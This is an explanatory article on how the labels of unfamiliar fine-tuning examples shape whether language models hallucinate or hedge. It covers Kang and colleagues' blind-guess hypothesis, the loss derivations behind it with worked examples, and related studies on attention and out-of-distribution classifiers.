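# How the labels on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples shape what language models say when uncertain

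## What unfamiliar fine-tuning examples are and what they are said to do

An unfamiliar fine-tuning example is a question-answer pair that requires knowledge a language model lacks when fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning data contain many such examples, mostly by accident. Interest in them comes largely from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these examples shape how a model responds whenever it has little relevant knowledge. Their argument suggests a way to get models to answer "I don't know" instead of giving confident wrong answers, a well-known failing.

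### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. It computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model better predicts a vast body of general text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The result is called the base model.

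A base model stores many facts in its weights, but some less reliably than others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the model's errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, the base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Earlier studies reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that the less often a concept appears in a model's pretraining text, the more often the model fabricates information about it.

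A base model is also hard to question because it only continues text, and it may well follow a question with another question. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next. They collect prompts, pair each with a target response, called the example's label, and train the base model further to give such responses a high probability. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates its own responses and training favours the ones that score well.

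Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual label gives a model two signals at once. Take a training prompt that asks who somebody was, with a paragraph of biography as the label. The paragraph shows the model how long, detailed and confident an answer should be, and that it should give an answer at all. It also requires particular facts. If the base model already knows those facts, it can follow both signals. Otherwise, it picks up the manner of answering much more easily than the facts, because fine-tuning sets are small and a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably.

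Becker and colleagues measured how often ordinary fine-tuning data contains unfamiliar claims. They took 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations, and split the responses into single claims. They then questioned a small base model, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, to see which claims it could recall. It consistently recalled 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge, leaving roughly one in five that it would be trained to state without reliably knowing. A larger model would presumably recall more, but the result suggests that unfamiliar material is a normal part of fine-tuning.

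### Wrong answers and cautious ones

A hallucination is a plausible response that is factually wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it, because each has the form of a correct answer. The differences between them suggest that the model had no stored date and was guessing.

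A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. The spectrum starts with a plain "I don't know" and continues to partial abstentions, in which a model says it doesn't know but answers anyway. The survey also counts refusals to prevent harm, such as declining to explain how to make a weapon, but here abstention means only declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

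*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) uses "hedging" in a narrow sense, for words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". In the wider sense, hedging is any cautious response to uncertainty, including abstaining, voicing doubt, or leaving out a detail one is unsure of. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing in the text marks them. For example, a biography that leaves out the year of birth may avoid an error without using any softening words.

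Models sometimes express doubt, but too rarely for readers to rely on it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedging.

### What makes an example unfamiliar

Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar when it resembles the fine-tuning examples in style but requires concepts beyond the base model's knowledge. The same question can therefore be unfamiliar to a small model and familiar to a large one, and it may be easy for a person. An unfamiliar question can still have a correct label, and in most fine-tuning sets it usually does.

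The definition excludes inputs that are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on prompts of the form "Write a biography for" followed by a name, as Kang and colleagues did with one of theirs. If a user enters the name of a minor official whom the pretraining text hardly mentions, the form of the request is routine and only the knowledge is missing. If the user instead pastes in a garbled table, the input itself is unlike the fine-tuning prompts. According to Kang and colleagues, models tend to produce plausible falsehoods in the first situation and nonsense in the second, and their claim concerns only the first. To keep the second out of their experiments, they test each model on questions held out from the same collection they used for fine-tuning. The test questions therefore match the training questions in form but differ from one another in how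 much the base model learned about them in pretraining.

Kang and colleagues measure what the base model knows with an unfamiliarity score. Before fine-tuning, they give the base model a few worked examples from the task, followed by the question of interest (few-shot prompting). The worked examples show the model what sort of answer is wanted, so that a failure is less likely to come from misunderstanding the format. They then score how badly the model does. For multiple choice, the score is how little probability the model gives to the correct option; for short answers, it is the number of wrong responses among several samples; and for biographies, it is the number of false facts. A fine-tuning example counts as unfamiliar if its question scores above a chosen threshold, and as familiar otherwise.

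The score is a fairly rough proxy because it reflects the base model's failures but not their cause. A question that needs a difficult inference from well-known facts would also score high, although the model would be failing for lack of skill. The threshold also divides examples into two groups, when familiarity is a matter of degree. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use four levels. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if the base model gets it right under every one of several few-shot prompts and "Unknown" if it never does, with two grades in between. Becker and colleagues assess each claim in a response separately by asking the base model several differently worded questions about it. They can therefore find that the model can give a person's profession but not her birthplace. Claims seem the better unit for long answers, since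 a single biography is rarely all familiar or all unfamiliar.

### The claim

Kang and colleagues claim that when a fine-tuned model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it tends to give the kind of response that its fine-tuning data paired with other questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

Kang and colleagues reason that the base model's internal representations already link a familiar question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to bring out that link. For an unfamiliar question, there is hardly any link. The model can still reduce its overall error across the unfamiliar examples by learning the response that does best on average when the question is ignored, which they call a "blind guess". They hypothesise that the model learns to give this response to unfamiliar training questions and falls back on it when it meets unfamiliar questions later. The less the base model knows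 about a question, the closer its response should come to the blind guess.

They illustrate the idea with two women. Bridget Driscoll, who died in 1896, was the first pedestrian on record in Great Britain to be killed by a motor car. Two versions of a fine-tuning set could both ask who she was. In one, the label is a detailed biography covering the circumstances of her death, her birth in Ireland, and her life in Surrey with her husband. In the other, the label is just "Bridget Driscoll died in a motor accident." Both labels are true, but the detailed one contains facts the base model may well not know.

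Someone then asks each of the resulting models about Edith Wilson, the second wife of the American president Woodrow Wilson and First Lady from 1915 to 1921. The model trained on detailed biographies gives a detailed biography in which she was First Lady from 1958 to 1962, married Lyndon Johnson in 1934, and had earlier worked as a seamstress in Philadelphia. All of these details are false. The model trained on short labels correctly answers "Edith Wilson was a former first lady", hedging by leaving out details. The first model had learned from a true biography that a question about a person calls for dates, a marriage and an occupation, so it supplied them, even though nobody had taught it a falsehood.

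In their caption, Kang and colleagues call this figure a "conceptual visualization". It illustrates the claim with one training question and one test question, but gives no counts or error rates. It also leaves room for a simpler explanation. The two training sets differ in answer length as well as in how much unfamiliar detail they contain, and a model that has learned to write one short sentence about everybody will make fewer mistakes simply because its answers contain fewer claims. Showing that the unfamiliar examples in particular are responsible requires changing the labels on those examples and leaving the rest alone, which the paper's controlled experiments do.

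The figure that Kang and colleagues use to introduce their claim arguably shows a partly familiar question. Both models in it evidently retain the fact that Edith Wilson was a First Lady. A blind guess that ignored the question could not have included that fact. They acknowledge among their limitations that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are only partly unfamiliar, and they leave a finer description of these cases to future work.

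This claim is distinct from two related ones. The first is that language models struggle to learn new facts through fine-tuning at all. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues among several studies to that effect, but Kang and colleagues treat it more as a premise and focus on what a model learns instead of the facts. The premise is only partly true. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a small model for many passes over 8,000 unknown facts mixed with 8,000 known ones, it eventually answered about 95% of the unknown training questions correctly. It learned the question-and-answer format within the first pass or two, and the new facts later. The idea that a model falls back on a blind guess for its own training examples therefore fits short training better than long training. Memorising those answers would still help little with the next unfamiliar question,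 since one obscure fact rarely implies another.

Another related claim is that learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. In the same experiment, the model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak as it trained on the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues call the resulting errors hallucinations, but they use the word only for questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they are describing forgetting. Kang and colleagues study questions the base model could not answer. The same unfamiliar examples can cause both harms, but a remedy for one need not help with the other, because a model that remembers every old fact may still invent answers to questions it never knew how to answer.

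### Where the idea came from

The claim about language models grew out of work on simpler networks, mostly image classifiers, by an overlapping group at UC Berkeley.

- In 2023 two workshop papers appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning: Kang, Setlur and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, which shares its abstract. They reported that as inputs grow less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to converge on a constant, often a cautious one.
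- The full paper followed in October 2023, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, and came out at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.
- In March 2024 Kang and Wallace, with three co-authors, released the first version of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples*, which carried the idea over to language models.
- The conference version appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, the North American meeting on computational linguistics.

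Kang and colleagues relate the two lines of work in a paragraph that appears in the 2024 version but not in the NAACL text. They write that the constant output of a network without pretraining reflects the training data as a whole, while the default of a fine-tuned language model reflects the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

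## Theory: the best answer a model can learn without using the question

The constant output of an image classifier and the blind guess of a fine-tuned language model both solve the same problem, which is to choose one output for a whole set of training examples without seeing the inputs. The best output is the one with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly an output fits its label and is the quantity that training reduces. The best output therefore depends on the loss formula and on which examples the average includes.

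### The best constant for each kind of loss

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the label 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Suppose that label $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the examples, and that a model gives label $k$ the same probability $q_k$ whatever the input. Its average loss is

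$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how spread out they are. It doesn't contain $q$, so no choice of output can change it. The other term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the best constant output is the label frequencies. If 70% of the labels are "yes" and 30% are "no", the model should give "yes" a probability of 70%. Giving it 100% would make the loss infinite on every "no".

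Networks that predict a number are often trained with squared error, $(y-c)^2$ for a label $y$ and a prediction $c$. If $c$ has to be the same for every example, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $\sum_i (y_i - c) = 0$, so the best prediction is the mean of the labels. For example, if a network had to estimate the ages of three people aged 20, 30 and 70 without seeing their photographs, its best output would be 40, although nobody in the set is 40.

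A network can also predict a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, by giving a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from constants, the loss is then $\ln \sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. The best $\mu$ is again the mean of the labels. With that $\mu$, the average loss is $\ln \sigma^2 + V/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the average squared distance of the labels from their mean. This loss is smallest at $\sigma^2 = V$. For the three ages, $V$ is about 467 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 21.6 years.

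In the appendix to their 2023 paper on simpler networks, Kang and colleagues set $\sigma$, rather than $\sigma^2$, equal to $V$. This is evidently a slip, since it would give the three ages a standard deviation of 467 years. It doesn't affect their point that labels usually vary much more across a whole dataset than for any one input. A network that falls back on the best constant Gaussian will therefore output a larger $\sigma$ than usual. A network trained with squared error has no output for uncertainty, and its prediction just moves towards the mean.

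In reinforcement learning, the model instead receives a reward for the response it picks. Let $\bar R(a)$ be the average reward for response $a$ over all the questions. A model that ignores the question and picks $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ receives an average reward of $\sum_a \pi(a)\bar R(a)$. This is a weighted average of the $\bar R(a)$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The best policy is therefore to always give the response with the highest average reward.

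The two kinds of training can therefore lead to different blind behaviour on the same data. If B is correct for 40% of the questions and A, C and D for 20% each, a model trained with cross-entropy does best blind by giving B a probability of 40%, while a model rewarded only for correct answers does best by always picking B. If several responses tie for the highest average reward, any mixture of them is equally good. Kang and colleagues observe that the best blind response under reinforcement learning is typically risk-averse, avoiding very low rewards whatever the question. Whether that means guessing or abstaining depends on the sizes of the rewards.

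### Which examples go into the average

The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the best constant over the whole training set. For $N$ examples with labels $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where "arg min" means the output at which the average is smallest. The blind guess is the best constant over the unfamiliar examples only, a set that Kang and colleagues call $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$:

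$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, which is a target response in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning.

A network that starts from random weights has learned nothing at the start, so all of its examples are unfamiliar and the two definitions are equivalent.

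Pretraining separates the two because, as Kang and colleagues argue, it makes the familiar examples much easier to fit. Once the model gives the correct answer to a familiar question a probability near 100%, that example adds almost nothing to the loss or to the gradient, which training uses to update the weights. Most of the remaining gradient comes from questions the model can't answer, so their labels have the most influence on what it does when it has no answer.

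### A worked example

This example follows the design of one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, with round numbers. There are 200 multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The base model can answer 100 of them, and each letter is the correct answer to 25 of those. The other 100 are unfamiliar; 50 are labelled B and 50 are labelled C.

The blind guess uses only the unfamiliar labels, so it gives 50% each to B and C and nothing to A or D. The OCS uses all 200 labels, of which 25 are A, 75 are B, 75 are C and 25 are D. The table shows the results when a model gives each of these outputs, or a uniform guess, for every question.

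| Output | A | B | C | D | Average loss, unfamiliar questions | Average loss, familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OCS | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.98 | 1.53 |
| Blind guess | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The blind guess has the lowest loss on the unfamiliar questions, but it would do very badly on the familiar ones, because half of them have A or D as the correct answer. It helps only if the model uses it just for questions it can't answer. A model that did this, and answered all the familiar questions almost perfectly, would have an average loss of about 0.35 over the whole set. Using the OCS on the unfamiliar questions instead would raise the average to 0.49, and using it on every question would raise it to 1.26.

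The two hypotheses therefore predict different outputs. Given a new unfamiliar question, a model that falls back on the OCS should still give A a probability of one in eight, while a model that falls back on the blind guess should give A a probability near zero. The predictions differ only because the labels on unfamiliar questions are distributed differently from the labels on familiar ones. If answers were evenly spread in both groups, the OCS and the blind guess would both be 25% for each letter, and we couldn't tell from the model's output on unfamiliar questions which one it had learned.

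A small calculation suggests that a model can restrict the blind guess to unfamiliar questions without a special part to detect them. A language model computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Suppose fine-tuning has given B and C a fixed score of 0 and A and D a fixed score of −3, and suppose that knowing the answer adds 6 to the correct letter's score.

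On an unfamiliar question, the model adds nothing to the fixed scores, and the probabilities are about 2%, 48%, 48% and 2%, close to the blind guess. On a familiar question whose answer is A, the score for A rises to 3 and its probability to 91%. The fixed scores are the same for both groups, but they determine the model's preference only when knowledge doesn't override them. A real model is far more complicated, but the calculation shows that a default can depend on familiarity even though no part of the model checks for it.

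### What the argument needs

Something inside the model has to differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. In the calculation above, the difference was the missing 6 points. This assumption is reasonable, since Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' internal representations seem to carry some information about their uncertainty. But the difference may not be clear-cut. If the base model has firmly learned something false, the 6 points go to the wrong letter, and the model gives a confident wrong answer that has little to do with the labels on its unfamiliar examples. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a related error, in which the model follows an association that was common in pretraining even though it has learned the relevant facts.

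The model must also not have memorised the unfamiliar examples yet. Once it has, as Kaplan and colleagues' small model eventually did, it can do well on them without a blind guess, and further training does little to maintain the guess.

How strongly training pushes towards memorisation depends on the labels. In the worked example, the best blind guess still leaves a loss of 0.69 on each unfamiliar question, and the model can reduce it further only by learning which questions go with B and which with C. If every unfamiliar question is instead labelled "I don't know", a model that can tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones reaches a loss of almost zero on the unfamiliar ones without learning any new facts. The default learned from abstention labels should therefore survive longer training than one learned from invented or correct answers, provided that the model can separate the two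 groups well.

For the learned default to carry over to new questions, they must also set off the same internal signal as the unfamiliar training questions did. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training examples, but this doesn't mathematically guarantee that the default will carry over. It seems most likely to do so when the new questions come from the same collection, as in Kang and colleagues' tests. It is less certain when a question is on a different subject, or when the model half-recognises a name and confuses it with another.

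### What a model can still read off the question

A model that falls back on a blind guess still uses part of the question. Its output reflects at least that the question is unfamiliar, and can usually reflect much more, such as the type of answer needed. It's possible to tell that "When was she born?" needs a date and "Who wrote it?" needs a name without knowing either answer.

The cross-entropy derivation extends to this case. If the training examples are grouped by some feature of the question, such as whether it asks for a date, and the model gives one output per group, the best output for each group is the label frequencies within it. Finer grouping never raises the lowest loss the model can reach, because the model could always ignore the extra information. Training therefore favours any cue that is easy to learn and helps predict the answer. Without grouping, the best output is the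 OCS. If the model separates familiar from unfamiliar examples, the best output for the unfamiliar group is the blind guess. If it also separates types of question, it has a separate blind guess for each type.

Kang and colleagues define a single distribution for all unfamiliar questions. This is adequate for multiple choice, where every answer is one of the same few letters. For open questions, the "averaged answer" has to mean a distribution of plausible answers to that type of question, not a numerical average like 40 for the three ages. A model that has learned the distribution of birthdays in its training labels will usually produce a specific birthday drawn from it.

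This helps explain why a guess can look so much like knowledge. The uncertainty is in the distribution, and a reader sees only one answer drawn from it. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for the same man may have been drawn this way.

For long answers, it makes more sense to apply the idea at each step where the model needs a fact than to the whole response. In a training set of biographies, no two labels are the same, so the best single distribution over whole responses would give each training biography an equal chance. A model that followed it literally would answer a question about Edith Wilson with somebody else's biography. But language models produce text a word or part of a word at a time, and each step depends on the question and the text so far. After "She was born in", a model that lacks the birthplace can fall back on the places that usually follow such words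 and still keep the name it was asked about.

### Learning to neglect the subject

The derivations give the output that minimises the loss, but they don't show how training produces that output. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose a mechanism. A model asked for a person's occupation can recall what it has stored about that person, or take a shortcut and name something generally associated with occupations, such as "actor". They argue that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts strengthens the shortcut.

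They prove this for a very small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. It has a single layer and sees only two tokens (units of text), one for the subject, such as a person's name, and one for the type of question. An attention mechanism gives the tokens weights that add up to 1. Each token contributes a score for every possible answer, and the model adds up the scores in proportion to the weights:

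$$\text{scores} = \alpha \cdot (\text{scores from the subject}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{scores from the question type}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention on the subject. The score that the subject gives to its own correct answer is the "fact salience", which measures how well the model has stored the fact. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the output comes to depend on the question type alone.

Whether a model still gives the correct answer when $\alpha$ falls depends on the fact's salience. Suppose that a generic answer leads the correct one by 1 point in the scores from the question type, and that the subject adds nothing to the generic answer's score. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the correct answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5 if the fact has a salience of 1.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, it loses by 0.3 to 0.8, but a fact with a salience of 9 would still win by 1.8 to 0.8. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally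 that a model that answers every question correctly with balanced attention can get some wrong when only its attention changes, even though the facts are still stored.

Another of their theorems describes how fine-tuning shifts the attention. For each training example, they calculate how far the scores from the subject point towards the correction the model needs to make, and do the same for the scores from the question type. If the scores from the question type point further towards the correction, the training step lowers the attention on the subject. This affects every subject that appears with that type of question, because all of those prompts use the weight that was changed. Training on poorly stored facts tends to lower the attention on the subject, and training on well stored facts counteracts this. A third theorem links storage to frequency by showing that a fact's salience has a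 lower bound that grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

These results depend on strong simplifications. Each token has a fixed representation unrelated to any other token's, pretraining makes a single pass over the data, and the weights stay within set limits. The fine-tuning theorem gives the direction of individual steps in the attention weights, but doesn't prove that the final output will match the label frequencies of the unfamiliar examples. In a numerical run of the one-layer model, attention on the subject did fall to about zero during fine-tuning, and accuracy fell steeply.

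Ghosal and colleagues then tested the prediction on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, a question set that covers both famous and obscure subjects, and kept for training only those whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They trained one model on the half with better-known subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, and another on the half with lesser-known subjects, such as Edwin Wallock. Both halves had the same answers, so the best guess from the question type alone was the same for both models. The test questions all had other answers, so a model relying on that guess would get them wrong.

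The model trained on well-known subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the other model. It also paid more attention to the words naming the subject, as the theory predicts. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and a gap appeared as less popular questions were added. This matches the idea that a model can still recall well-stored facts after a loss of attention that would make it fail to recall weakly stored ones.

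Ghosal and colleagues found similar gaps with ordinary mixtures of answers, which give a model less reason to neglect the subject than training it to answer "actor" to every question about occupations. On history questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data whose facts it had stored best, 55.6% after training on the half whose facts it had stored least well, and 58.8% after training on all of it. On PopQA and another set of factual questions, training on a random half of the data gave much better results than training on the lesser-known half. This also fits the theorem, because a random half contains well-stored facts that push attention back towards the subject.

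The accuracy figures don't show which wrong answers the models gave, so they are weaker evidence that the models fell back on "actor" in particular. "Unfamiliar" also has a different meaning in the theory and the simulations, where every fine-tuning fact has already appeared in pretraining and the poorly stored ones are merely rare. A fact that never appeared could be seen as an extreme case with a salience near zero, but Ghosal and colleagues don't study it separately. Their main concern is that models can also give the guess on questions they could have answered, a problem that Kang and colleagues' hypothesis leaves out.

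### A phase with statistics but no individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a small language model trained from scratch learned facts. They invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city, and generated biographies in varied wording. No fact about a person could be worked out from the others. They measured the model's loss on the words that gave the facts, using phrasings it had not seen for that person, so that repeating a memorised sentence wouldn't help.

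They compared this loss with a "no knowledge baseline", the lowest loss possible for a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. This baseline is the entropy of the answers, by the derivation for cross-entropy. If 100 birthplaces were equally common, the baseline loss on a birthplace would be $\ln 100$, about 4.6.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned the overall frequencies of the answers, which quickly brought its loss to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a while before the model began to connect people with their own facts. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues think this is because a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the answers depend on the person. The pattern held when they varied the model's size and the training settings,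 and even when they replaced attention with a different mechanism.

During the plateau, then, the model gives the best answer available from the type of question alone. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can reach such an output and stay there. But it doesn't distinguish the OCS from the blind guess, because the model knows none of the people at that point, so every training example is unfamiliar.

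Zucchet and colleagues also traced the plateau to attention. They saved one model's attention patterns at different stages of training and imposed them on a second model that was learning from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau, but it learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones. Early on, the first model was attending less to names and more to the words that showed what kind of fact was coming. This resembles the neglect of the subject that Ghosal and colleagues describe, although here the model passes through it on the way to learning facts.

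The model's later behavior is harder to fit with the idea of a default. Once the model had begun to learn facts about the people in its training set, Zucchet and colleagues tested it on people it had never seen. It gave confident wrong answers instead of returning to the no-knowledge baseline, though with less confidence than it showed for people in the training set. So a model can go through a phase of well-judged guessing and then stop guessing that way as it gains knowledge.

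This need not contradict Kang and colleagues. As the model learned about more of the people in its training data, fewer examples remained on which a cautious spread of answers would lower the loss, so training did less and less to preserve that spread. On that reading, a blind guess persists only if the training data keep including examples that the model can't answer. Even so, the result is a warning against assuming that the third condition holds, that new unfamiliar questions set off the same response as old ones.

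The two accounts also disagree about what changes during fine-tuning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its stored information about the old ones within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention, and concluded that the damage was mostly in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that store associations. Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, found a shift in attention. The tasks may explain the difference. Ghosal and colleagues' models had to learn a new question format, and with it how much attention to give the subject, while Zucchet and colleagues kept the format and changed only the people.

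## Controlled experiments on classifiers: distant inputs give a near-constant output

Training does not specify what a network should output for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. In their 2023 paper on simpler networks, Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become more OOD, a network's output often moves towards the optimal constant solution (OCS). The OCS is the single output that would have had the lowest average loss on the training set. This is arguably more surprising than the blind guess that a language model learns from unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, because these networks were not trained on any OOD inputs.

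The finding also conflicted with a common view that networks make arbitrary and confident mistakes on strange inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already reported some evidence against this view in 2016, when they observed that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. A classifier's OCS is the label frequencies, which are usually spread over many classes, so a drift towards the OCS would look like a loss of confidence. Kang and colleagues tested whether the same drift occurs under other losses, where the OCS is quite different.

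### The datasets and the two measurements

The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets and tested on shifted versions of the same tasks. ImageNet had two shifted test sets and the other seven datasets had one each, which makes nine pairings.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | Photographs with artificial corruptions of varying strength |
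| ImageNet, photographs, cut down to 200 classes | Artistic renditions of the same classes, and separately sketches |
| OfficeHome, product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images from some countries | Skin images of patients from other countries |
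| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Faces with added blur |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviews by other users |

In principle, none of these shifts changes the correct answers. A sketch of a dog should still be labeled a dog, and blurring a face doesn't change the person's age. The image networks were convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across a picture. The model for the reviews was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Some networks learned to classify using cross-entropy, some learned to predict a number using a Gaussian distribution, and some learned to predict the reward for each possible decision using squared error.

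To measure how far a test set was from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a simple second model to tell the two apart. The OOD score is the average probability this model assigns to test examples being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and a score of 1 means the model separates them perfectly. For images, the second model was a linear classifier using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

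The score measures how easily a model can tell two datasets apart, which isn't quite the same as how hard the new dataset will be. A test set made up only of the red cars from the training set would get a high score because it is so uniform, even though the network had trained on every picture in it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the score works well for the datasets they used.

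They also measured how far the network's outputs were from the OCS. For rewards, they used the average squared difference. For probabilities, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

where $P$ is the network's output for one input and $Q$ is the OCS. With ten equally common classes, $Q$ gives each class 10%. A network that gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly is at a distance of 2.22 from the OCS. If it gives that class only 50%, the distance falls to 0.51, and at 10% it is zero.

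This distance can be compared fairly only between test sets with similar mixes of labels. If 90% of the training labels are "healthy" and 10% are "diseased", a fully confident prediction of "healthy" is 0.11 from the OCS, while a fully confident prediction of "diseased" is 2.30 from it. Predictions on a test set with more healthy patients would therefore seem closer to the OCS on average, even if the network were just as confident.

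### What the experiments found

Outputs were generally closer to the OCS on test sets with higher OOD scores. Kang and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting, and the trend was fairly consistent across losses, network types and types of shift. But each point in their plots is an average over a whole test set, so the distance can fall because every output moves a little closer to the OCS or because some move a lot closer while others stay confident.

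A simpler explanation would account for part of the result. If distant inputs just made all of a classifier's scores smaller, its probabilities would become more equal. When the classes are equally common, the OCS assigns them equal probabilities, so the classifier would approach it without having learned anything about label frequencies.

Results with the other losses help rule out the explanation that the outputs simply shrink. Kang and colleagues trained networks with the Gaussian loss on CIFAR10 and on the handwritten digits in MNIST, then distorted pictures by adding noise to cars and rotating the digit 6. The predicted variance rose as the pictures became stranger. The OCS for this loss has a large variance, so the outputs were moving towards the OCS. The outputs of networks that predicted rewards also moved towards strongly negative numbers, which shrinking wouldn't produce.

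The evidence from text is much weaker. To make the shift in the Amazon reviews larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews from new users. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary inputs, so this probably also selected outputs closer to the OCS. A fairer comparison would have been with misclassified reviews from the original users. The Amazon reviews were the only text dataset, so almost all the evidence for a drift towards the OCS comes from images.

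### How a distant input could lose its influence

Kang and colleagues propose that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lose their influence as they pass through the network, until little is left except numbers that don't depend on the input. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, that describe the input. It multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer.

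A layer's output depends on how large the features are in the directions that its weights use. For example, a layer might have two input features, weights of 2 and 0, and a bias of 0.5. A familiar input with features of 3 and 0.5 produces $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 6.5$. An unfamiliar input with features of 0.5 and 3 produces 1.5, although its features are just as large overall. The bias makes up about 8% of the first output and a third of the second.

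The signal loss compounds over several layers. If each layer let through only 60% as much signal from an unfamiliar input as from a familiar one, about 8% as much would be left after five layers. The output would then come almost entirely from the biases.

Kang and colleagues looked for each part of this process in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a larger one trained on CIFAR10.

1. They measured how much of each feature list lay in the main directions used by the next layer's weights. This share fell as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs.
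2. They measured the size of the features after multiplication by the weights. In the later layers, it was smaller for stranger inputs, and the gap grew from layer to layer.
3. They set the signal at a late layer to zero and let the remaining layers compute an output from the biases. The result was close to the OCS, both for classification and for predicting rewards.

The third result is perhaps the most interesting, because minimizing the loss doesn't directly require it. Training adjusts the biases to work together with the features of real inputs, and no training image has features of zero, so the biases alone could in principle have produced an output with no resemblance to the OCS.

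They repeated the analysis on a network trained on ImageNet and saw the same trends. The trends also held for the MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with or without normalisation layers, which rescale the features to control their size. All of these were image networks, so it remains unclear whether the same process occurs in a language model.

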